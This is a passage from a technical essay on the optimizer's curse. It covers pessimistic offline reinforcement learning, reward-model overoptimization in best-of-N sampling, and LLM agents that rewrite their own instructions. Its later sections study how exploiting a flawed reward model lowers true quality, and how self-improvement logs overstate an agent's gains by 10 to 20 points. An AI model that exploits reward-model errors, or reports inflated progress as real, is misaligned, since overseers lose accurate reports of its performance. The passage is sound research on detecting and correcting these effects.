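Pessimism and shrinkage both choose B. An agent that reported B's pessimistic score as its expectation would forecast 0 but get 1.0 on average. If someone offered the agent a sure 0.5 instead of either action, it would accept and give up an average of 0.5.

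No single value of c fixes this. The agent would need a penalty of 1.2 standard deviations for A and 1.0 for B to turn these readings into calibrated forecasts, and it would need a bonus for readings below the prior mean. The penalty can also be too small to correct a bad choice. If A's reading were 4.5, the agent would choose A because its score of 0.5 is higher than B's 0, even though A would be worth 0.9 on average and B 1.0.

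Over many pairs of options like these, the penalty makes the agent's choices worse than they would be with raw readings:

| Method | Average score or forecast | Average true value obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of two standard deviations | −1.66 | 0.23 |
| Shrinkage with the right prior | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With only two options, the agent passes up A too often. A penalty becomes useful when there are many options, because the highest readings are then far above the prior mean, and luck has raised the noisy ones most. Suppose thirty options are measured as noisily as A and thirty as precisely as B. The highest noisy reading averages 4.6, but that option is worth only 0.9 on average. The highest precise reading averages 2.9, and that option is worth 1.4 on average. An agent that compares raw readings usually takes a noisy option. A penalty of two standard deviations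 lowers the noisy average to 0.6 and the precise one to 0.9, so the agent takes a precise option more often than not.

*On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists avoiding the optimizer's curse among the known merits of pessimism. This is true in the sense that a pessimistic agent rarely gets less than its score. But the score is not a calibrated forecast of the chosen option, because the agent gets more than its score on average (an average disappointment of −1.88 in the table above). An agent can be both cautious and calibrated if it chooses by the penalized score and reports a separate forecast. If it reported the posterior mean of its choice, it would forecast 0.23 on average and get 0.23.

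### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin, Yang and Wang extended the penalty to tasks with several steps. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, assumes that a task lasts H steps and that each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. It starts at the last step and works backwards:

1. For every state and action, estimate from the data the reward plus the value of the state that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ, which is larger where the data are thinner.
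3. If the result is below 0, raise it to 0. If it is above the most the agent could still earn, lower it to that amount.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the value of the state.
5. Move one step earlier and repeat.

Suppose one action at the last step has an estimate of 0.7 and a penalty of 0.1, and another has an estimate of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5. Subtracting the penalties gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent plans to take the first action and records a value of 0.6. If an action one step earlier leads to this state and has an estimated reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 0.1, its score is 0.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. Without penalties, the same plan would be valued at 0.9. The penalties add up over the steps, so the recorded value of a long plan can be far too low.

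The algorithm comes with a guarantee about the agent's choices. It applies if every estimate in the first step of the procedure lies within Γ of the right figure. The designer picks Γ so that this holds with high probability for all states, actions and steps at once. The agent's plan then falls short of the best possible plan by no more than

2 × E[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H],

where the average is over the states and actions that the best plan would pass through.

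Xiao and colleagues give the proof for a single step, assuming each estimate is off by at most its penalty. The chosen option is then worth at least its score, which is its estimate minus its penalty. That score is at least as high as the best option's score, because the agent picks the highest score. The best option's score is below its true value by at most twice its penalty, because the estimate may be too low by as much as the penalty and the agent then subtracts the penalty as well. The agent therefore loses at most twice the best option's penalty. In the hospital example, the best treatment's penalty is 0.165, and all eleven estimates are within their penalties of the true values about 99 percent of the time. When they are, the agent loses at most 0.33, however little data it has on the other ten treatments.

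Only the penalties along the best plan appear in the bound, so the dataset can contain many bad actions, some recorded only once, without weakening the guarantee. The agent can also outperform the people who produced the data if they took the good actions often enough. In a task with a small table of states and no randomness in where actions lead, the penalty at each step of the best plan is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of times that step appears in the data.

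If the data rarely contain the best plan, the bound is too large to be useful. Jin and colleagues prove that, for tasks in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, apart from factors that depend on the number of features and steps. The guarantee also requires the records to come from the environment where the agent will act, so a hospital could not rely on it if its patients had changed since it collected its records.

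### Penalties in practice

Researchers had working pessimistic methods before this theory was complete. In 2020, Yu and colleagues and Kidambi and colleagues separately applied pessimism to world models, which are networks trained on the recorded data to predict the next state and reward. An agent can practise inside a world model without risk, but it tends to find situations where the model errs in its favour. Yu and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each predicted reward. A common measure of that uncertainty is the disagreement between several models trained on the same data.

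Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning, also from 2020, adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the network rates highly and raises the values of actions that appear in the data. If the network gives a value of 10 to an action missing from the data and 7 to the recorded action, this term lowers the first value and raises the second. The method needs neither a world model nor an explicit measure of uncertainty. Like taking the lower of two critics' estimates, it is designed to produce low estimates, so its values are not meant as forecasts either.

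Later work has mostly concerned the form of the penalty. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Q-learning that subtracts a penalty in every update, and stresses that the learning rate and the penalty together determine how much data the agent needs. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) analyses a penalty that depends on both how much an action's outcomes vary and how often the action appears in the data, so the agent doesn't heavily penalize actions with steady results. With a common form of this penalty, however, raising the value of a possible next state can lower the score of the action that leads to it, and repeated updates may then fail to converge. Setting a minimum size for the penalty prevents this.

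*From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) bases the penalty on distance. Before training, the algorithm measures how far each recorded state and action lies from its nearest neighbours in the data. If that distance is unusually large, it subtracts a penalty from the recorded reward, and then it trains as usual. Because the algorithm computes the penalties only once, they add little computation to training. Distance is an imperfect measure of error, since an estimate can be accurate far from other data and wrong close to them.

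Some methods are pessimistic without an explicit penalty. When an agent uses logged decisions to estimate how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would do, it usually gives extra weight to logged actions that the new policy would take more often than the old one did. Large weights make the estimate noisy, so designers often limit them. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) reports that with some ways of limiting the weights, the remaining penalty is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect their ranking and the agent can choose the policy with the highest estimate.

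### When optimism does equally well

Xiao and colleagues asked whether pessimism is the best rule for a fixed dataset. They compared three rules for making a single choice between k options, with nᵢ observations of option i. The pessimistic rule subtracts a multiple of 1/√nᵢ from each option's average, the neutral rule uses the averages unchanged, and the optimistic rule adds the same multiple. If every option has the same number of observations, all three rules make the same choice.

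In the worst case, all three rules have an average loss of about one over the square root of the smallest nᵢ, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no rule can do much better. Adding or subtracting the adjustment makes little difference here because the adjustment is never much larger than the noise in the least-observed option. In the worst case, that noise hides the best option, and being cautious doesn't reveal it.

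The rules behave very differently on particular problems. Pessimism works well whenever the data contain many observations of some good option. Optimism works well when the data contain many observations of all the options that are worse than some good one, so that the agent can rule them out. In tests with 100 options, pessimism did best when the data concentrated on the best or tenth-best option, while optimism did best when the data contained many observations of the poor options and very few of the good ones.

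No rule can be close to the best on every problem. For example, a rule that favors the first of two options does well only when that option is better. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule with sound worst-case performance, there is some problem on which another such rule does far better, and that the ratio of their losses grows without limit as the data increase. Both losses may be small by then, so the result concerns relative performance.

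One argument for pessimism is that the conditions it needs are easier to meet. Xiao and colleagues imagine choosing m of the k options at random and giving them unlimited data, while the rest get one observation each. The guaranteed limit on the loss is then lower for pessimism than for optimism with a probability of at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!.

This is one half for two options with one well observed, five sixths for four options with two well observed, and 251/252 for ten options with five well observed. In simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also rose quickly towards 1 as the number of options grew. Real datasets may favour pessimism further, because the records of doctors and drivers mostly contain actions that work reasonably well.

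Xiao and colleagues also judged each rule's loss relative to how hard it is to estimate the best option's value from the data. By that standard, pessimism is nearly optimal, while the optimistic and neutral rules can be arbitrarily worse. This result is more a description of pessimism than an independent reason to adopt it, because accepting the standard means excusing large losses when the best option is poorly observed, which is where pessimism does badly.

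### What caution costs

A pessimistic agent turns down good actions that rarely appear in the data. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays out half the time, and all the data come from it. The agent is about ten times as uncertain about the second arm as about the first, so with a large enough penalty for uncertainty, it pulls the first arm in all 100 rounds it plays, whatever the second would have paid.

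An agent loses little by comparison when it tries the second arm. If that arm pays out a tenth of the time, five tries lose the agent an average of 2 of the 50 payouts it would otherwise get. If it pays out nine tenths of the time, an agent that switches after five tries gains about 40. In Ni and colleagues' alternative, which has no penalty, the agent considers many possible machines that fit the data and learns a strategy that does well on average across them. That strategy includes testing the unknown arm early. It did slightly worse than pessimism when the second arm was bad and much better when it was good. Its advantage depends on the agent having many rounds to use what it learns. An agent that acts only once, or that could cause irreversible harm with a single try, has less to gain.

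Without a penalty, the agent needs another defence against overestimates. In realistic tasks, Ni and colleagues have it simulate long sequences of actions in its world models. The target for each update is the sum of the simulated rewards plus a discounted estimate of everything that follows, which is the part most prone to inflation. With a discount factor of 0.99, that estimate keeps 95 percent of its weight after 5 simulated steps, 53 percent after 64 and less than 1 percent after 512. Errors in the world models build up over long sequences, so the agent stops simulating when the models' predictions differ too much. It uses uncertainty to decide where to stop planning rather than subtracting it from the value. Across 33 datasets, the method roughly matched the leading pessimistic algorithms, and it set new records on seven. It was strongest where the recorded behaviour was poor, as the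 slot machine example suggests.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling*, likewise argue that pessimism prevents agents from generalizing beyond their data. Their agent draws a world model at random for its imagined steps, favouring models consistent with its current value estimates. They report better results than the best existing methods on standard benchmarks. Their method subtracts nothing for uncertainty, but it penalizes the agent for straying from a reference policy and limits how much the policy can change in each update. Some of the caution therefore applies to the choice of actions instead of the value estimates.

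Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several penalty weights on simulated control tasks. On two tasks with a running robot, a weight of 5 performed noticeably worse than weights of 0.5 and 1, while on a third task the weight hardly mattered. The researchers compared the weights by running the trained agents in the tasks. A hospital with only old records cannot do that, so it has to set the penalty from theory, similar problems or a guess. A dataset with many options provides evidence about the prior that shrinkage needs, but not about how much risk the hospital should accept.

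### Deferring to a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar needs some other way to learn. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealized agent that can hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a program known to be safe. The agent assigns probabilities to a large collection of world models and updates them with Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

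1. It collects its most probable world models until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 percent.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst case across those models.
3. It draws a world model and a model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would achieve in that world.
4. If the mentor's figure exceeds the worst case by more than a random margin, or if even the best plan has a worst case of 0, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

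Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's own plans do at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can surpass the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin at each step to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time.

The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, even if its designers don't know how to describe the event. The proof uses a world model that matches reality until the event occurs and gives zero reward forever afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, the data can't provide evidence against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps it among the models it considers. Any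 plan that causes the event then has a worst case of 0, and the agent either prefers another plan or defers.

The required pessimism can be extreme. The probability that the agent breaks a precedent is at most (1 − β) divided by the prior probability of the imagined world model. If that prior probability is one in a thousand, the agent needs a β of 0.99999 to limit the risk to 1 percent or less. The agent also treats unprecedented good events like catastrophes, so it leaves discovering anything radically new to its mentor. The design is intractable except with very simple collections of models, and it assumes that the true world is in the collection. It also doesn't guarantee how soon the agent will match the mentor.

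Cohen and Hutter's agent eventually makes accurate forecasts about its own behaviour. As it gathers experience, the world models it still considers come to make the same predictions about the results of the actions it actually takes, so its worst-case estimate approaches the true value. An agent with a fixed dataset gathers no new experience, so the gap between its cautious score and the true value remains.

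### Choosing a policy that can pass its evaluation

Someone who chooses a policy from data often has to show afterwards that it works. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) builds this requirement into the choice of policy. In its setting, each person in a randomized trial received one of several treatments. An analyst uses part of the data to decide which treatment each kind of person should get, and the rest to evaluate that decision. As with the refugee programs, the evaluation relies on people who happened to receive the treatment the new policy would give them. If the policy differs greatly from the random assignment, there are few such people, and the estimate of its benefit is too noisy to show that the policy works.

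Inference-aware policy optimization therefore aims for both a large expected improvement and a large z-score, which is the improvement divided by its standard error. The method calculates all the best compromises between the two. Suppose two people would benefit equally from a treatment, but the first person's outcome has a standard deviation of 1 and the second's 0.1. Under simple assumptions, treating both gives an expected z-score of 2. Treating the second person for certain and deciding the first person's treatment almost entirely at random gives a z-score of 10, with about half the expected benefit. Most of the compromises involve some randomness of this kind.

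Bastani and colleagues applied the method to a trial of flu vaccination reminders, in which about 680,000 pharmacy patients were randomly assigned one of 22 text messages or no message. A model trained on 70 percent of the data predicted that giving every patient the best message for them would raise the vaccination rate by 20 percent. On the remaining data, the gain was 3.5 percent and not statistically significant. Because there were 23 options, only 4.5 percent of patients had been assigned the one this policy chose for them. The inference-aware policy achieved a similar gain of 3.5 percent, but its choices matched enough patients' assignments for the result to be significant at the 95 percent level. A more cautious policy achieved about half the gain and was significant at the 99 percent level.

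The method helped the analysts find a policy whose benefit they could demonstrate, but it didn't correct the model's forecasts, which remained far too high for every candidate policy. The pharmacy should therefore quote the gain measured on the held-out data.

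## Picking the best of many answers with a flawed reward model

In best-of-N sampling, a language model generates N answers to the same question, a second network called a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The scores are imperfect estimates of each answer's value, so the optimizer's curse applies, often with hundreds or thousands of options. As in offline reinforcement learning, the estimates come from a fixed set of data, and returning a bad answer doesn't correct them.

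Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons in which a person picked the better of two answers to a prompt. If the answers score r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that people prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Scores of 3 and 2 give 73 percent, as do scores of 103 and 102, so training determines only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Developers mostly judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs correctly, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* A reward model can rank every pair correctly even if its scores don't predict the value of any quantity.

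### Quality rises, then falls

To measure what best-of-N does to true quality, researchers need a judge they can consult thousands of times. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, picked answers with the small models, and had the large one score the picks. As N grew, the large model's scores rose and then fell, following

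quality gained = d(α − βd), where d² = log N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far the chosen answers depart from the language model's usual ones, while α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to that of a single random answer at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with the number of answers, N, this decline takes many answers. If quality peaked at N = 20, the gain would be gone at about N = 9,700. The researchers chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

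More training data raised quality and reduced the decline. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the gain from M comparisons, assuming that the quality of answers follows a bell curve. The comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about others, so the system can at best find the top answer among those 2M. The highest of n values from a bell curve grows only with the square root of log n, so the limit grows with the square root of log M. Squaring the number of comparisons, from a thousand to a million for example, raises the limit by about 41 percent. This square-root pattern explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter judge.

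Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. When quality and noise are independent and equally variable, the chosen answer is worth half its score on average, as in the earlier shrinkage examples. If both variances are 1, going from 10 answers to 1,000 raises the disappointment from 1.09 to 2.29, but it raises the quality by the same amount. Gao and colleagues call this kind of error regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Their formula matches the shrinkage formula, in which a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the reward model must also make errors of another kind to produce the fall.

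### Heavy tails and systematic errors

A reward model may make a few enormous errors. Suppose quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right but gives the remaining one a large bonus unrelated to its quality. The table shows the average quality of the chosen answer when every bonus is 10, and when bonuses vary so much that the answer with the largest bonus is always chosen.

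| Answers drawn | Every bonus is 10 | Bonuses vary enormously |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 answers, about ten receive a bonus. If the bonuses are equal, the reward model still picks the best of those ten, and quality keeps rising as N grows. If the bonuses vary enormously, it picks the answer with the largest bonus, which is no better on average than a random answer.

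In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for answers that score above a threshold, assuming that errors are independent of quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average quality back to that of an ordinary answer. If the errors have a very light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit as the threshold rises.

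The researchers then examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 answers from a language model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search for text with extreme scores found nothing remarkable. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the fall in earlier experiments came from errors that depend on quality.

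They give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Quality again has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores answers exactly unless their quality is between −1 and 1, where its errors have a standard deviation of 2. The average quality is 0.74 for answers that score above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.34 for those above 3. Most answers that score above 3 are mediocre ones with large errors. As the cutoff rises further, the average reaches a low of about 0.3 and then climbs slowly towards 1, the best quality at which the reward model makes errors, although the researchers state that it keeps falling to 0. The example still shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors can make stricter selection worse over a wide range of cutoffs.

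Errors can also come from a feature that the reward model wrongly rewards, such as length or a confident layout. If the feature is unrelated to quality and all the variables are normally distributed, it acts like ordinary noise, and the chosen answer's quality keeps rising as more answers are sampled. If the feature is strongly enough correlated with low quality, quality falls from the start. If quality rises and then falls, the relationship between score and quality is different among the highest-scoring answers.

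### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

Reward models learn from typical answers, so their scores may be least reliable for unusual ones, which a larger N is more likely to turn up. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize such answers. They adapt a technique that rewards an exploring agent for visiting situations in which a network predicts badly, and turn the reward into a penalty. Their method works as follows:

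1. Take a trained reward model and leave it unchanged. For any answer, record the features that its first ten layers compute.
2. Have the language model answer a set of training questions. Nobody needs to mark these answers.
3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the reward model's features for these answers.
4. For a new question, draw N answers. Calculate each answer's reward score and the predictor's squared error, and put both on a common scale with mean 0 and variance 1.
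5. Subtract a multiple of the error from the score, and return the answer with the highest result.

The predictor should do well on answers like those it trained on and badly on unfamiliar ones. Suppose one answer has a score of 2.0 and an error of 1.5, while another has a score of 1.0 and an error of −0.5, which means it is more familiar than average. Subtracting the errors from the scores with equal weights gives 0.5 and 1.5, so the system returns the second answer. This is the same kind of penalty as in pessimistic planning, but unfamiliarity replaces the standard deviation of the noise.

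The researchers tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model with about 3 billion parameters, and a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then tested it on other GSM8K problems, on the harder mathematics of MATH-500, and on BigBench-Hard, which covers mostly other kinds of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, followed by the percentage at N = 512:

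| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. In Yu and colleagues' figures, accuracy with the penalty still fell 1.5 points from its peak, although they describe it as rising steadily with N. Using the penalty alone gave a gain of 8.8 points, so most of the improvement came from choosing familiar answers, whatever their reward score. On the other two tests, using the penalty alone worked best. The researchers attribute this to the reward model being so unreliable on harder questions that using its scores at all does harm.

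Part of the gain probably comes from formatting. The prompts asked for the final answer in a set format, and the researchers note that the penalty filters out answers that don't follow it. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, tidy solution near the top of 1,000 answers, although the solution was wrong and didn't follow the format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Many BigBench-Hard questions are multiple-choice, so an accuracy of 1.7 percent is worse than guessing, which also suggests that many of the chosen answers were marked wrong because of their format.

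When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9 percent. Among predictors that learned the reward model's features, simpler ones reached 81.3 to 82.2 percent, while those that reproduced the features most closely reached only 78.4 and 80.2 percent, apparently because a very good predictor also does well on unfamiliar answers.

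Yu and colleagues also prove that their penalty beats plain best-of-N in a simplified model, where the reward model responds to some features that don't affect quality. Every quantity in the simplified model follows a bell curve, so plain best-of-N never gets worse as N grows, but it achieves only a fixed share of the best available quality. That share is 71 percent if irrelevant features account for half the variance of the scores. The proof therefore supports the penalty but doesn't explain the drop in quality at large N that the penalty is meant to prevent.

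### Staying close to the usual answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the choice can depart from what the language model usually produces. They prove that the shortfall from an ideal choice is at most roughly

C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. C is larger when the language model rarely produces good answers, and ε is the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as N grows because a good answer is more likely to turn up. The second grows because rare errors turn up too. For example, if the reward model overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest correctly, ε is only 0.01. But a system that draws 10,000 answers has a 63 percent chance of including at least one overrated answer.

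In best-of-N, a single number controls both how widely the system searches and how much it trusts the scores. The alternative separates the two with a second setting, β:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the weights, (score − λ)/β or 0 if that is negative, average 1.
3. Draw answers in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

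Suppose four answers score 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.25 the cutoff is 0.3, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer 70 percent of the time and the second-highest 30 percent of the time. With β = 0.5 it returns the highest-scoring answer only 53 percent of the time, while best-of-N always returns it. The cutoff procedure gives the best trade-off between a high score and a penalty called the chi-squared divergence, which grows steeply when the system makes rare answers much more common. For a fixed β, the guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

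The researchers compared the two methods at N = 8,192. These are the relative changes in accuracy on GSM8K, compared with a single answer from the language model Mistral-7B, with the reward models in order of size:

| Reward model | Best-of-N | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% |
| ArmoRM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model but gave up part of the gain with the strongest. The comparison also favours the method, because the researchers report results for the best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They found the two methods perform about equally when N is well chosen.

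Yu and colleagues argue that this method is too conservative. It penalizes every departure from the usual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong, so it can reject answers that are unusual because they are good. Huang and colleagues concede that their method may be too cautious when the reward model already underrates answers. Adam Block worked on both methods, so the criticism comes partly from someone who helped develop the earlier one.

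The earlier paper's objection to best-of-N also partly applies to the penalty. A system that subtracts a penalty still picks the answer with the highest of N imperfect scores. If the reward model overrates a familiar kind of answer, the predictor detects nothing unusual, and a larger N makes such an answer more likely to win. The chi-squared method limits the damage from errors of any kind, provided they are small on average. The familiarity penalty has no comparable guarantee outside its simplified model, though it did better than best-of-N on all three tests, even at the best N.

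### Turning a score into a forecast

Both methods are meant to improve the choice, and the experiments measured only how often the chosen answers were correct. Neither group asked whether the system could predict how often they would be. As in pessimistic planning, a penalized score is not a forecast of how good the chosen answer will be. Gao and colleagues came closer to studying such forecasts. They rescaled their small reward models on held-out comparisons and tracked the disappointment, which is the gap between the small and large models' scores. But they found no formula that fitted the small models' scores well enough to predict that gap.

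A developer could forecast how often the chosen answers will be correct by measuring their accuracy on held-out questions. For new GSM8K problems at N = 512, the forecast would be about 81 percent. But the same system, with the same penalty, got only 10 percent right on MATH-500, so the forecast holds only for similar questions. It also gives every answer the same chance of being right. The developer should use the accuracy at an N fixed in advance rather than the peak accuracy, because each peak in the first of the two GSM8K comparisons is the highest of ten measurements and so tends to be slightly too high.

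## Agents that keep their own best-scoring changes

A language-model agent can choose among versions of itself, much as best-of-N sampling chooses among answers to one question. The agent proposes several changes to its own instructions or code, scores each new version on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. It then repeats the process from the version it kept. The test questions are the selection set, because the agent uses the scores on them to decide which version to keep.

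The agent's log overstates its progress because it records the winning scores as gains. If four new versions are exactly as good as the current one, and each gain measured on 16 questions contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, the highest-scoring one will appear to gain about 9 points on average.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied this loop with small Qwen language models on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school math problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each round, the model received its current instruction and four questions it had answered wrongly, then wrote four rewrites of the instruction. The researchers measured true accuracy on 600 held-out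 questions that were not used to choose between instructions.

### A model of one round

In Hu and Tang's model, the measured gain of a rewrite over the current instruction has three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error.

True gains follow a bell curve with mean m and variance τ². The shared error arises because the agent compares every rewrite with the same current instruction on the same questions. It moves all four measured gains together, so it doesn't affect which is highest, and it averages zero on a fresh selection set. Each rewrite also has its own error, with variance σ², which causes the optimizer's curse. The agent should therefore shrink each rewrite's lead over the round's average by the usual factor, s = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

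An agent can estimate this factor without any extra tests if its log records the result for every question:

1. For each pair of rewrites, take the difference between their results on each question (1, 0 or −1) and calculate its variance across questions. Average over the pairs, halve the result and divide it by the number of questions. This gives σ².
2. Subtract σ² from the variance of the measured gains within a round to get τ², as in empirical Bayes.
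3. Combine these figures over the rounds so far and calculate s.

Suppose two rewrites disagree on 4 of 16 questions, and each is right on two of the four. The difference between their scores on a single question has a variance of 0.25, half of it from each rewrite. The noise variance of one rewrite's average score, σ², is therefore 0.125 / 16, or about 0.0078, which is a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If the measured gains have a standard deviation of 12.5 points, the variance of the true gains, τ², is also about 0.0078, and the shrinkage factor τ² / (τ² + σ²) is one half. The best of four rewrites is expected to beat the round's average by 12.9 points, but only 6.4 of those points are real. With 256 questions, the lead would be 9.4 points, of which 8.8 are real.

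To check the estimates, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite in some runs on the held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the winner's true lead was between 1 and 51 percent of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. The factor estimated from the log differed from the true share by 0.10 on average. Shrinking the winners' leads brought their average within 0.6 points of the true average, compared with 5.0 points for the raw leads. The estimate was much less reliable in a single run.

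Keeping a rewrite only if it beats the current instruction makes the overstatement worse, because most rewrites do harm. After the first round, only 4 to 39 percent of them improved on the current instruction. Suppose a rewrite truly lowers accuracy by 5 points and its measured gain has noise of 5 points. It will look like an improvement 16 percent of the time, and when it does, its measured gain will be too high by 7.6 points on average.

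A Bayesian agent would therefore require more than a positive measured gain. If all the noise is independent, the posterior mean of the true gain is above zero only when the measured gain exceeds −mσ²/τ². Suppose rewrites lose 5 points on average (m = −5), their true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points (τ), and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 (σ). The threshold is then 20 points. On a set of 16 questions, a rewrite would have to produce at least four more correct answers than the current instruction.

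### What happened over whole runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their design and hypotheses before starting the main study of 336 runs. The basic agent was greedy, meaning that it accepted the best rewrite whenever its measured gain was positive. It reused the same selection set for all 20 rounds. The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points, for models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters:

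| Model and task | True gain, 16 questions | True gain, 256 questions | Final score too high by, 16 questions | Final score too high by, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, but by only 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, agents with 16 questions logged an average improvement of 12.5 points while their true accuracy fell slightly. Using 256 questions also led to clearly better instructions on TREC, but not on the other two tasks.

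Agents that start from a good instruction have less to gain, so their reported gain can be entirely overstatement. Hu and Tang gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, an instruction from one of its own earlier runs and let it continue. With 16 questions it reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while its true accuracy changed by −1.5 and 0.2. With 256 questions it reported gains of 6.0 and 3.6 points, and its true gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

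### More accurate reports without better choices

Across 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the agents overstated their gains by an average of 10.8 points, and the true gain averaged 6.2 points. Shrinking the lead of each accepted rewrite by the factor estimated from the log reduced the average error to 0.7 points. The correction was less accurate for individual runs, because it removed too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks.

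Hu and Tang also tried to improve the choices themselves. Their Bayesian rule accepted the rewrite with the highest posterior mean if both that mean and the measured gain were positive, using a prior from earlier pilot runs. Another rule, select-then-confirm, chose a rewrite with half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. This applies the idea of the double estimator to acceptance. The true gains with 16 questions were:

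| Model and task | Greedy | Bayesian rule | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.8 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −2.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | −4.3 | 1.1 |

On average, the Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 points worse to 0.1 better. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy, which could easily be chance. A conventional significance test did much worse on TREC because, with 16 questions, it hardly ever accepted a change.

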